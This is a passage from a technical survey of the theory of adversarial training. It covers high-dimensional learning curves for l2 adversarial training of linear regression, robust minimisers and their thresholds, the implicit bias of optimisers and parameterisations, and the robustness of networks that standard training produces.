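For linear regression on Gaussian data, Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations that predict the whole learning curve of adversarial training under l2 attacks. Under these equations, adversarial training acts like standard training with a ridge penalty, except that the learning rate and the weight of the penalty both change as the fit improves.

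### Large dimension instead of small steps

Sabelli studies one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which draws a new example for every update. The d-dimensional input x is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and the target is w* · x, possibly with Gaussian label noise. For each example, the algorithm finds the exact worst perturbation of radius ε and takes a gradient step of size η/d on the perturbed example, where η is called the learning rate. Time is t = k/d after k updates, so one unit of time uses d examples.

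The noise still matters after the learning rate is divided by d. If the inputs have average variance 1, the squared length of x is about d, so a step of standard training shrinks the residual r on its own example by a fraction of about η. The step also moves the weights in the random direction of x, which adds about η²r²/d to their squared length. Over the d updates in one unit of time, these additions total order η², however large d is.

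Gu and colleagues keep the dimension d fixed and let the step size η go to zero, so this accumulated noise vanishes. Sabelli instead keeps η fixed and lets d grow. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023) had derived a limit of this kind for standard training in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, treat both limits in one framework for two-layer networks, also under standard training.

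As the dimension d grows, randomness averages out of any statistic that sums over many directions, such as the loss or the length of the weights. Sabelli proves that these statistics stay close to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations over any fixed period in which training reaches no kink. For any a below ½, the error is at most C/dᵃ, where C does not depend on d, except with a probability that falls faster than any power of 1/d. The theorem also covers logistic regression on two Gaussian classes.

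To check the theorem, Sabelli ran stochastic gradient descent 30 times with η = 0.3 and ε = 0.3. The spread between the highest and lowest robust loss narrowed around the predicted curve as d increased. Logistic regression with ε = 0.1 gave the same result. The simulated data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so these runs don't test how well the theorem describes real data.

### An adaptive learning rate and ridge penalty

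Let g(w) be the average ordinary loss, and suppose there is no label noise. The residual (w − w*) · x is then Gaussian with variance 2g, so its average absolute value is c√(2g), where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The robust loss at one example is ½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)², and averaging it over the data gives

R(w) = g + cε‖w‖₂√(2g) + ½ε²‖w‖₂².

Let q = ‖w‖₂/√(2g), which compares the length of the weights with the typical size of a residual. Differentiating R gives

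∇R = (1 + cεq)∇g + (ε² + cε/q)w.

This matches Sabelli's formula for the drift. The first bracket multiplies the ordinary gradient and so acts like a higher learning rate. The second shrinks the weights, as a ridge penalty would. Dividing the second bracket by the first gives the effective ridge weight λ, the weight that a ridge penalty would need at the higher learning rate. For ε = 0.1, the values are:

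| q | Multiplier of the ordinary gradient | Ridge term | Effective ridge weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

The multiplier appears because the attack enlarges every residual by ε‖w‖₂, which strengthens the pull towards the target. The ridge term appears because the attack also moves each input along w. When the residuals are large relative to ‖w‖₂, q is small and adversarial training mostly resembles ridge regression at the original learning rate. As the fit improves, q rises, the multiplier grows linearly with q, and the ridge term falls towards ε².

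This simple form depends on the Gaussian assumption. The extra pull is the average of sign(r)x, which points in the same direction as ∇g when the inputs are Gaussian. For other distributions it can point in a different direction, and then a change of learning rate does not fully describe its effect.

Both adaptive terms come from the gradient of the robust loss, so they belong to the induced penalty and survive as η goes to zero. The learning rate adds noise. Sabelli describes the two together with a stochastic differential equation,

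dw = −η∇R dt + η√(2R · S/d) dW,

where W is a Brownian motion. The size of the noise depends on the robust loss R, which stays positive even when the model fits the clean data perfectly.

Ridge regression with the same adaptive learning rate and penalty has the same drift as adversarial training but slightly less noise. The attack adds the same amount to every residual, whereas a higher learning rate multiplies each one. At ε = 0.1 and q = 10, the noise variance is about 11% higher under adversarial training. Sabelli proves that over a fixed period the ordinary loss and squared weight norm of the two methods differ by at most a constant times 0.18ε², if both quantities stay within positive bounds. The constant can grow with the length of the period. In simulations with d = 800, the predicted curves for the two methods were close for several values of ε.

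### The minimiser without label noise

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, had already worked out which weights minimise R for Gaussian data without label noise. Below a radius ε₋ the minimiser is w* itself, so the attack changes nothing. Above a larger radius ε₊ the minimiser is zero. Between them it is the ridge solution

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Sw*,

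for a value of λ that depends on ε. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, this solution keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the true weight. It therefore shrinks the weights most where the inputs vary least. The two radii are

ε₋ = c‖w*‖₂ / √(w*ᵀS⁻¹w*) and ε₊ = (1/c) · √(w*ᵀS²w* / w*ᵀSw*).

If every input has variance 1, the two thresholds for ε are 0.80 and 1.25 for any w*. At ε = 1, λ is also 1, so the minimiser is half of w*. When w* has length 1, this minimiser has a robust loss of 0.449, compared with 0.5 for both w* and the zero vector.

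The lower threshold exists because the robust loss has a kink at w*, where every residual is zero. A small move away from w* raises the term cε‖w‖₂√(2g) in proportion to the distance moved. If the move shortens the weights, it also lowers ½ε²‖w‖₂² in proportion to the distance, but for small ε the rise is larger. The threshold can be low if w* relies on directions in which the inputs vary little. With two inputs of variance 1 and 0.01 and equal true weights, ε₋ falls from 0.80 to 0.11, while ε₊ barely changes.

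Label noise removes the lower threshold. The residuals at w* are then no longer zero, the kink disappears, and the gradient of R at w* is a positive multiple of w*. Any positive ε therefore shrinks the weights. Xing and colleagues measure errors against w* · x rather than the noisy target, and remark that the two versions of the loss have similar properties, but only their version has this threshold.

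When ε lies between the thresholds, a finite sample generally does not determine the robust minimiser exactly, even without label noise. Ordinary least squares can recover w* from enough noiseless examples, but the robust minimiser also depends on S, which has to be estimated. Xing and colleagues propose estimating w* and S by standard methods and then computing the ridge solution from them. The estimation step can then use other knowledge about the model, such as that most true weights are zero.

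### Where training ends at a finite learning rate

With a constant learning rate, one-pass training does not settle at the minimiser of R, because the noise never dies out. If q converges, Sabelli shows that its limit solves a fixed-point equation. Let a = 1 + cεq and b = ε² + cε/q be the two brackets in the drift, so that λ = b/a, and let w_λ be the ridge solution for that λ. Also let G = 1 + 2cεq + ε²q², which is the ratio of the robust loss to the ordinary loss. Without label noise, the equation is

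q² = (1 − GP) · ‖w_λ‖₂² / (2g(w_λ)) + GQ,

where P = (η/2d) Σ sⱼ²/(asⱼ + b), Q = (η/2d) Σ sⱼ/(asⱼ + b), and the sums run over the eigenvalues sⱼ of S. The value of q determines the ridge weight λ, which determines the ridge solution. That solution, together with the noise from the learning rate, must then have the same ratio q. As η goes to zero, P and Q vanish for any fixed q, and the limit of training recovers the three cases of Xing and colleagues.

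The final ordinary loss is g(w_λ)/(1 − GP), which requires GP to be below 1. Sabelli proves that the equation has only one such solution if ε is at most about 109 times the square root of the smallest positive eigenvalue of S. The proof assumes that q converges. In simulations with d = 800, q did converge for various learning rates, radii and covariances, and the equation predicted its limit correctly.

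Solving the equation for inputs of variance 1 and a w* of length 1 gives:

| Epsilon | Learning rate η | Effective ridge weight λ | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.0023 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.456 |
| 1 | → 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.449 |

At ε = 0.3, the minimiser fits the clean data perfectly, but training with η = 0.3 ends with a robust loss 36% above the minimum. At ε = 1, the learning rate affects only the noise, not the ridge weight. With η = 0.3, the robust loss ends at 0.529, worse than the 0.5 a model with zero weights would achieve.

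Sabelli describes the final weights as the solution of a ridge regression. This is accurate for the weight along any single direction, where the noise vanishes as d grows, but not for the whole weight vector. At ε = 1 and η = 0.3, the ridge solution has length 0.5, and the final weights lie about 0.21 away from it. This gap comes from tiny errors spread over all d directions, which raise the ordinary loss from 0.125 to 0.147.

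### No constant learning rate is always safe

In standard training without label noise, any constant learning rate below 2d/tr(S) brings the weights steadily closer to w*, where tr(S) is the sum of the input variances. Sabelli shows that adversarial training has no such safe constant. In the large-dimension limit, the squared distance from w to the robust minimiser ŵ changes at the rate

−2η(w − ŵ) · ∇R + 2η²R · tr(S)/d.

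The first term, the progress made by the gradient, goes to zero as w approaches ŵ. The second term comes from the noise and stays nonzero because R is positive at the minimiser. In standard training, the ordinary loss g replaces R and goes to zero along with the progress term.

The distance keeps shrinking only if η stays below a limit that falls to zero as w approaches the minimiser. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, ε = 0.3, and w differs from a w* of length 1 by a small vector perpendicular to it. The limit on η is 0.47 when the difference has length 0.1, and 0.053 when it has length 0.01. In standard training the limit is 2 in both cases. A constant learning rate can still bring the loss down to the levels in the table above, but getting closer to the minimiser requires a learning rate that decreases during training.

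Sabelli compares two ways of choosing the learning rate at each moment. The Polyak step shrinks the distance to the minimiser as fast as possible, and equals half of the limit just described. Exact line search reduces the robust loss as fast as possible. Both are idealised, because computing them requires w* and the distribution of the data.

The two rules differ most when some directions of the input vary much more than others. If the input variances average 1, the ratio of the line-search step to the Polyak step contains the factor

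(s̄ + λ) / (tr(S²)/d + λ),

where s̄ is the average variance of the directions, weighted by how much each contributes to the remaining error. A second factor depends on how far the current ridge weight is from its final value. Suppose that tr(S²)/d = 5.25 and the remaining error lies in directions with a variance of about 0.5. The factor above is then 0.10 for λ = 0 and 0.54 for λ = 5. Line search is therefore too cautious when the ridge weight is small, and a larger epsilon reduces the problem by raising the ridge weight.

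Simulations with d = 800 agreed with this account. When tr(S²)/d was 1.12, the two rules performed similarly for values of ε below, between and above the two thresholds. When it was 5.25, they differed more, and a larger ε reduced the difference. In separate runs, the differential equations also predicted the robust loss under both rules, even though both rules depend on the current weights and Sabelli's theorem assumes a learning rate fixed in advance.

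### Training on a finite data set

One-pass training uses each example only once, so it cannot memorise noisy targets. On a finite data set with more parameters than points, a linear model can usually fit every target exactly, including the noise. The kink at zero residual then returns, as does the threshold attack size below which the robust minimiser fits the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate this threshold for attacks in any norm.

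Among all exact fits, let ŵ be the one with the smallest dual norm. Since every residual is zero, each example contributes a whole range of possible gradients to the subdifferential of the robust loss,

ε‖ŵ‖∗ · (ρᵢxᵢ + εu), with ρᵢ anywhere from −1 to 1,

where u is a subgradient of the dual norm at ŵ. For the smallest-norm fit, u can be written as a combination Σ αᵢxᵢ of the n data points. The contributions can therefore cancel if ρᵢ = −nεαᵢ, which is allowed as long as nε|αᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i. Choosing the coefficients αᵢ from the dual of the smallest-norm problem gives the threshold

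ε̄ = 1/(n · max |αᵢ|).

Above ε̄, ŵ no longer minimises the robust loss. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that zero weights minimise this loss if and only if ε is at least ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖/Σ|yᵢ|, where ‖·‖ is the norm that bounds the attack.

For example, take the points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with targets 3 and 4. The smallest-norm exact fit is w = (3, 4, 0). Under l2 attacks, u = w/5 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the largest coefficient is 0.8 and the threshold is ε̄ = 1/(2 · 0.8) = 0.625. The weights become zero at 5/7 ≈ 0.714. Under l-infinity attacks, u = (1, 1, 0), the threshold is 0.5, and the weights become zero at 4/7 ≈ 0.571. In both cases, a small increase in radius takes the model from a perfect fit to one whose output doesn't depend on its input.

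Below the threshold, the preference for the smallest-norm fit comes from the induced penalty rather than implicit bias, so it does not depend on the starting point.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 60 points and 200 features. As they reduced ε, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas it approached zero gradually for ridge regression and Lasso. They found the same abrupt change in four other settings, including predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes.

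The threshold grew with the number of features per data point in most of these settings, and they connect this growth to robustness on new data. They support this with a bound under which an attack of radius ε_test raises the root-mean-square test error by at most ε_test/ε̄ times the square root of the robust training loss at ε̄, where the loss is taken without the factor of ½. For an exact fit, that square root equals ε̄‖ŵ‖∗, so ε̄ cancels and the bound is ε_test‖ŵ‖∗. A larger threshold therefore improves this guarantee only if the weights also become smaller.

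A radius below the threshold is not necessarily best for prediction either. With Gaussian label noise and enough data, the radius that Ribeiro and colleagues' prediction bound requires for l-infinity attacks is larger than ε̄, so the model does not fit the noise exactly. This radius does not depend on the scale of the noise, so they estimate it by replacing the unknown noise with random Gaussian numbers. On the wheat data, adversarial training with this radius performed about as well as Lasso with a cross-validated penalty. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) reports similar results for a default radius on a range of benchmarks.

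## How do the optimiser and the architecture change the solution?

When gradient descent selects a linear classifier by its robust margin, it measures the weights in the l2 norm, whichever norm limits the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that other optimisers use different norms. Reparameterising the linear model can have a similar effect. Under l-infinity attacks, the choice of optimiser or parameterisation can strongly affect how well the classifier withstands attacks on new data.

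### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method fixes a norm and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the linearised loss fastest for a move of unit size in that norm. The size of the move is the step size times the dual norm of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), the moves per unit of step size are:

- (−3, −4) for the l2 norm, which is gradient descent.
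- (0, −4) for the l1 norm. This method, coordinate descent, changes only the weight with the largest gradient.
- (−7, −7) for the l-infinity norm. This is sign descent, which practitioners usually run in a normalised form that moves every weight by 1.

As the step size goes to zero, steepest descent becomes steepest flow. Tsilivis and colleagues consider linear classifiers, the exponential loss and an attack in any lp norm that leaves the data separable. They prove that steepest flow in an lᵣ norm, from any starting point, brings the robust margin

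[ smallest y w · x − ε‖w‖∗ ] / ‖w‖ᵣ

to its largest possible value. Here ‖·‖∗ is still the dual of the attack's norm, so the attack determines the numerator and the optimiser determines the denominator. Equivalently, the flow tends towards the direction of the smallest weights, in the lᵣ norm, that give every attacked point a score of at least 1.

The proof is short. Let R be the sum of the robust exponential losses, m the largest robust margin for weights of unit lᵣ norm, and s the speed of the flow in that norm. A small move in the best direction raises every attacked score by at least m per unit of distance, so it lowers R at a rate of at least mR. Steepest descent lowers R at least as fast per unit of distance, and that rate equals s, so s ≥ mR. Over time R falls at the rate s², and therefore

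d/dt ln(1/R) = s²/R ≥ ms.

No single term in the sum exceeds R, so the lowest attacked score is at least ln(1/R). Up to a constant, this score is therefore at least m times the distance travelled, and that distance is at least ‖w(t) − w(0)‖ᵣ. Dividing by ‖w(t)‖ᵣ, which goes to infinity, gives a margin that approaches m. The argument requires ε to be strictly below the largest margin γ in the attack's norm. The theorem as stated also allows ε = γ, but then R cannot fall below 1.

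A single data point, (2, 1) with label +1, is enough to show the effect of the norm. Under an l-infinity attack, non-negative weights have the attacked score (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂. The three methods select these directions:

| Epsilon | Coordinate descent (l1) | Gradient descent (l2) | Sign descent (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
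| 1.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

At ε = 0.5, the selected classifiers withstand attacks of radius up to 2, 1.75 and 1.5 respectively. At ε = 1.5, the adversary can more than cancel the second feature, so all three methods drop it.

Tsilivis and colleagues also write the limit as the minimiser of ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖∗ among weights that give every clean point a score of at least 1, where λ grows with ε. As ε approaches γ, the ‖w‖∗ term dominates and the choice of optimiser matters less. At ε = γ, every classifier that still separates the attacked data has a robust margin of zero, so these classifiers tie under every norm.

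### When a small l1 norm helps

Under l-infinity attacks, gradient descent favours solutions with a small l2 norm, but the damage from the attack depends on the l1 norm. In d dimensions the l1 norm can be up to √d times the l2 norm, so limiting the l2 norm only weakly limits the damage. Earlier work therefore recommended regularising with the dual of the attack's norm. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the better choice of regularisation also depends on how sparse the data are.

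They assume that a linear "teacher" w* labels every input correctly even under attack, and bound the error under attack on new data for classifiers that maximise the robust margin. With n training points, the bounds are, up to constants and a shared term of order 1/√n,

- ‖w*‖₁ · (X∞√(ln d) + ε)/√n for the l1 norm
- ‖w*‖₂ · (X₂ + ε√d)/√n for the l2 norm

where X∞ and X₂ are the largest l-infinity and l2 norms of the inputs. The proof needs w* to be scaled so that every attacked score is at least 1. The published statement omits this condition, without which shrinking w* would make the bounds as small as desired. The comparison between the norms is unaffected, because rescaling w* multiplies both expressions by the same factor.

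A dense vector has d entries of ordinary size, and a k-sparse vector has only k nonzero entries. Leaving out the common factor 1/√n, the bounds become:

| Teacher | Inputs | l1 bound | l2 bound | Norm favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd | l2 slightly at ε = 0, then neither |
| k-sparse | Dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | l1, if k is small |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | l2 |
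| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) | Neither at ε = 0, then l1 |

The attack changes the comparison most when both the teacher and the inputs are sparse. For d = 512 and k = 4, ignoring constants, an attack with ε = 0.5 raises the l1 bound from 10 to 12 and the l2 bound from 4 to 27. An l2 solution may put small weights on many features that are usually zero. These weights add little error on clean inputs, but the adversary can perturb all of those features at once.

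With a dense teacher and sparse inputs, the l1 norm is the worse choice even under l-infinity attacks. In the same dimensions, with ε = 0.5, its bound is 1,535, against 301 for l2. The teacher uses all 512 features, so its l1 norm is large, while each input has only a few nonzero features and a small l2 norm. These are upper bounds, so the smaller one does not guarantee a smaller error.

### Sparse solutions from squared weights

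Coordinate descent is impractical for large models because it changes one weight at a time. A different parameterisation can give gradient descent a similar preference for a small l1 norm. A diagonal linear network computes w · x with

w = u₊² − u₋²,

where u₊ and u₋ are vectors of d parameters each and the squares apply entry by entry. Any w has this form, so the network can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model.

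Gradient flow on the parameters moves the weights differently. By the chain rule, if gⱼ is the derivative of the robust loss with respect to wⱼ, then

dwⱼ/dt = −4(u₊ⱼ² + u₋ⱼ²)gⱼ.

A weight therefore moves faster when its parameters are already large. Suppose two features have constant derivatives of −2 and −1, and every parameter starts at 0.001. When the first weight reaches 1, the second is 0.001, whereas in an ordinary linear model starting from zero it would be 0.5. Small initial values thus make the weights of the features with the strongest gradients grow much larger than the rest.

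The eventual limit follows from a more general theorem in Lyu and Zhu (2022), *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*. For diagonal networks, it implies that gradient flow favours parameters with a small l2 norm, among those that give every attacked point a score of at least 1. A positive weight wⱼ makes its smallest contribution to the squared l2 norm, wⱼ, when u₊ⱼ² = wⱼ and u₋ⱼ = 0. For a negative weight, the roles are reversed. The smallest possible value of ‖u₊‖₂² + ‖u₋‖₂² for a given w is therefore ‖w‖₁, so minimising the l2 norm of the parameters amounts to minimising the l1 norm of the weights.

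This equivalence between two optimisation problems does not prove that gradient flow solves them. The theorem guarantees only convergence to a point that satisfies certain necessary conditions for a minimum. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that convergence to the minimum itself can be proved for separable data.

### Simulations with linear models

Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent on linear models, gradient descent on linear models, and gradient descent on diagonal networks. The inputs had 512 dimensions, and in the main comparisons the teacher and the inputs each had either 512 or about 4 nonzero entries. For each training set, they first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate ε*, the largest l-infinity radius at which the data remain separable. They then trained with the attack radius set to fractions of ε* and measured the difference between accuracy under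 attack on the training set and on 262,144 new points. Almost every run classified the attacked training set perfectly, so this difference was close to the error under attack on the new points.

With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the three methods generalised about equally well in standard training. But in adversarial training with few data points, gradient descent on the linear model did more than 20 percentage points worse than the other two. With a sparse teacher and dense inputs, the other two methods did better in standard training, and their advantage was larger at ε = ε*/4. With a dense teacher and sparse inputs, gradient descent could still do better under attack, as the bounds suggest.

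The advantage of coordinate descent increased between ε = 0 and ε = ε*/4 but disappeared at larger radii, where the two methods select similar classifiers. In the dense case at ε = ε*/2, coordinate descent generalised better than gradient descent under attack but worse on clean inputs.

These results support the claim that the optimiser and the parameterisation matter, but the bounds did not predict the size of the effect, including the 20-point gap for dense teachers and dense inputs. The dense inputs were Gaussian and could lie arbitrarily close to the teacher's decision boundary, so the assumption that the teacher is always robust failed at every positive radius. The runs also stopped at a training loss of 0.001 or after a fixed number of steps, so they compare classifiers that had not yet converged to their limits.

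### Homogeneous networks

For deep networks, the path of training is much harder to analyse. Most results concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(x; cθ) = cʰ f(x; θ).

The exponent h is the order of homogeneity. A diagonal linear network has order 2, and a fully connected ReLU network with three layers and no bias terms has order 3, so doubling its parameters multiplies its output by 8. Networks with bias terms or skip connections are generally not homogeneous.

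As with a linear classifier, scaling up a homogeneous network that gets every training point right lowers the exponential loss without changing any prediction. The interesting quantity is again the direction of the parameters. The corresponding maximum-margin problem is to minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to

yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where δᵢ is the attack's perturbation.

A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem meets all the constraints and also satisfies

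θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), with λᵢ ≥ 0,

where λᵢ is zero unless the i-th constraint holds with equality. For ReLU networks, elements of the Clarke subdifferential take the place of the gradients. The parameters are thus a weighted sum of the gradients at the attacked support vectors. For a linear model under an exact attack this condition identifies the maximum-margin classifier, because the problem is convex.

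Lyu and Zhu proved that, when a homogeneous network is adversarially trained by gradient flow, the limit of its normalised parameters lies in the direction of a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on adversarial examples. The data need not be linearly separable. Their theorem covers l2 and l-infinity perturbations from FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method, a one-step attack that uses the input gradient rather than its sign.

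Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem with two main conditions besides homogeneity and mild regularity. The robust loss must go to zero, and multiplying θ by a constant must not change the perturbation. An exact attack meets the second condition because scaling the output does not change which perturbation is worst. Sign attacks also meet it because scaling θ does not change the signs of the input gradient. The unnormalised attack that Gu and colleagues analyse does not meet it, because under the exponential loss its perturbations shrink towards zero as the network becomes more confident.

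When training uses a weak attack such as FGSM, the theorem's constraints apply only to the points that the attack finds. The network can have a large margin on these points and still misclassify others within the same radius.

Lyu and Zhu also studied deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. They proved that, on separable data, gradient descent makes the direction of the product converge to that of the maximum-margin classifier for the unattacked data. This agrees with the result for ordinary linear models under l2 attacks, but it does not cover l-infinity attacks.

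### What a KKT point does not guarantee

The problem is generally not convex for networks with more than one layer, so a KKT point need not have the largest margin. For example, take the diagonal network and the data point (2, 1) again, with ε = 0.5, and suppose that all the parameters for the first feature are zero. The weights w = (0, 2) give an attacked score of exactly 1. They satisfy the KKT conditions because the derivative of a square is zero at zero, so the condition for the first feature holds automatically. But w = (2/3, 0) also gives an attacked score of 1, with a third of the l1 norm.

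The first solution is not a local minimum. Raising w₁ by a small amount c raises the attacked score by 1.5c, which allows w₂ to fall by 3c, for a net reduction of 2c in the l1 norm. In this example, gradient flow avoids the bad solution from any positive starting value of u₊ for the first feature.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in standard training the KKT point may not be a local optimum for diagonal linear networks and for fully connected ReLU networks of depth two. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* says that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, such as those with skip connections, is not well understood.

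### Other optimisers on homogeneous networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of homogeneous networks under standard training from gradient flow to steepest flow in any norm. The theorem now covers coordinate descent and sign descent, which an earlier version excluded because it required the squared norm to be smooth.

Let S be the sum of the exponential losses on the clean training data. Once S is below 1, the network classifies every training point correctly. From then on, the soft margin

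ln(1/S) / ‖θ‖ʰ

never falls, where ‖·‖ is the optimiser's norm. The numerator approximates the lowest score on the training data to within ln n.

The proof compares the relative growth rates of the numerator and denominator. If the parameters move at speed s, the denominator grows at a relative rate of at most hs/‖θ‖. For a homogeneous network, θ · ∇f = hf, so moving along θ lowers the loss substantially. Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast per unit of distance, so the numerator grows at a relative rate of at least hs/‖θ‖.

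A rising margin could still level off at a poor value. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues therefore also prove that any limiting direction of the parameters is the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem in the optimiser's norm. The limitations of KKT points apply here too. An extension to adversarial training with exact attacks seems plausible, because the worst-case score of a homogeneous network is also homogeneous in the parameters, but they do not prove one.

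The same framework is relevant to optimisers used in practice. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) identifies Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, with steepest descent in the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value), and notes that most analyses of implicit bias assume full-batch gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation for both optimisers, but only on smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLU activations.

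### Experiments on neural networks

In *The Price of Implicit Bias*, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks, choosing sign descent because coordinate descent was difficult to run. They first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms on random subsets of the MNIST images of 2s and 7s. Both methods used the full batch and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and the attack was PGD with ten steps of ε/5 in the l-infinity norm.

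In standard training, gradient descent and sign descent had similar test accuracy. In adversarial training with ε = 0.2, both reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but sign descent was on average 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images over three random seeds. Accuracy on attacked test images also fell late in training under gradient descent, but not under sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this decline, known as robust overfitting, may partly reflect an implicit bias that takes effect late in training.

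In a linear model, sign descent favours weights with a small l-infinity norm. This tends to spread weight over many features, which increases the damage from l-infinity attacks. The experiment shows that the optimiser can affect robustness, but the margin theory does not explain why sign descent does better.

The order reversed for convolutional networks with bias terms. When these networks were trained on subsets of MNIST covering all ten digits, gradient descent gave better accuracy under attack than sign descent. The difference generally grew as epsilon increased or the number of training images fell. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the architecture, since changing the parameterisation can alter the implicit bias of the same optimiser even in linear models.

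Step sizes could also explain the differences. The convolutional networks used 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at the larger values tested. The fully connected networks used the same nominal step size for both methods, but sign descent moved every weight by 10⁻⁵ per step, while the steps of gradient descent shrank with the gradient. The two methods may therefore have been at different stages of convergence, and the comparison does not separate the implicit bias from the effects of finite steps and finite training time.

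## Is gradient flow on unperturbed data already robust?

Adversarial training has less to add when standard training already produces a robust model. For linear classifiers on separable data, standard training converges to the most robust classifier if the optimiser suits the attack. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data can be far less robust than the most robust network of the same kind. In regression with noisy targets, robustness depends on when training stops.

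### Linear classifiers

The linear classifier most robust to an attack has the largest margin in the norm dual to the attack's, and steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm even on unperturbed data. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined these facts in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* to show that, on separable data, gradient descent gives the greatest possible robustness to l2 attacks, coordinate descent to l-infinity attacks and sign descent to l1 attacks.

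In the earlier example with the single data point (2, 1), the classifiers that standard training selects withstand attacks up to these sizes:

| Norm of the attack | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| l2 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| l-infinity | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

Unlike these runs, adversarial training requires a value of epsilon. Faghri and colleagues point out that it can miss the most robust classifier even when epsilon is the largest feasible radius. Adversarial training averages the loss over the data, so a classifier that gets one attacked point wrong but is very confident on the rest can have a lower loss than one that is barely right on all of them.

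The guarantee covers only the training points, and the common combination of gradient descent with l-infinity attacks is a mismatch.

The architecture also changes which attacks a linear model resists. Gradient descent on a linear convolutional network favours weights with few large Fourier coefficients. Faghri and colleagues show that this makes the model robust to attacks that limit the size of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation.

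### Networks that fit nearly orthogonal points

With a hidden layer, maximising the margin can reduce robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks of the form

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

The training set has m points of length √d in d dimensions, with a fixed share in each class. The points must be nearly orthogonal, with m at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. Any two points are then about √(2d) apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much larger than √d.

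Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, it converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network at such a point has an l2 perturbation of order √(d/m) that flips the predicted labels of all the training points. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ and differs between points only in sign. The result holds for any width and any starting point from which the flow fits the data, even though a network with one neuron per training point can withstand perturbations of order √d.

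The reason is that robust networks need long parameter vectors. Suppose that the training points are √d times the d unit vectors, with half in each class. For d = 100, the following networks all give every point a score of exactly 1:

| Network | Squared length of the parameters | Smallest perturbation that flips a training point |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, bias −1 | 204 | 5.0 |
| One neuron per point, no bias | 20 | 1.4 |
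| One neuron per class, no bias | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Each length assumes the scaling between the two layers that minimises it, which does not affect the output. Vardi and colleagues compare the first two networks, and merging the neurons of each class goes further in the same direction. In the first network, the negative bias keeps each neuron inactive except near its own point, but adds to the length that margin maximisation minimises. Without the bias, every point lies on the edge of the active regions of all the other neurons, so a small perturbation can activate all 50 neurons of the opposite class at once.

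The experiments used networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on random points with random labels in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000. The number of points went up to d^1.5, far more than the theorem allows. A perturbation well below √d in the predicted direction still flipped the classification of every point whose score was within 10% of the lowest. In the larger training sets, at least 92% of the points had scores in that range. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, these networks could only memorise them. Both the theorem and the experiments concern attacks on training points.

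### Clustered data and new examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each point is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, roughly enough to include every cluster.

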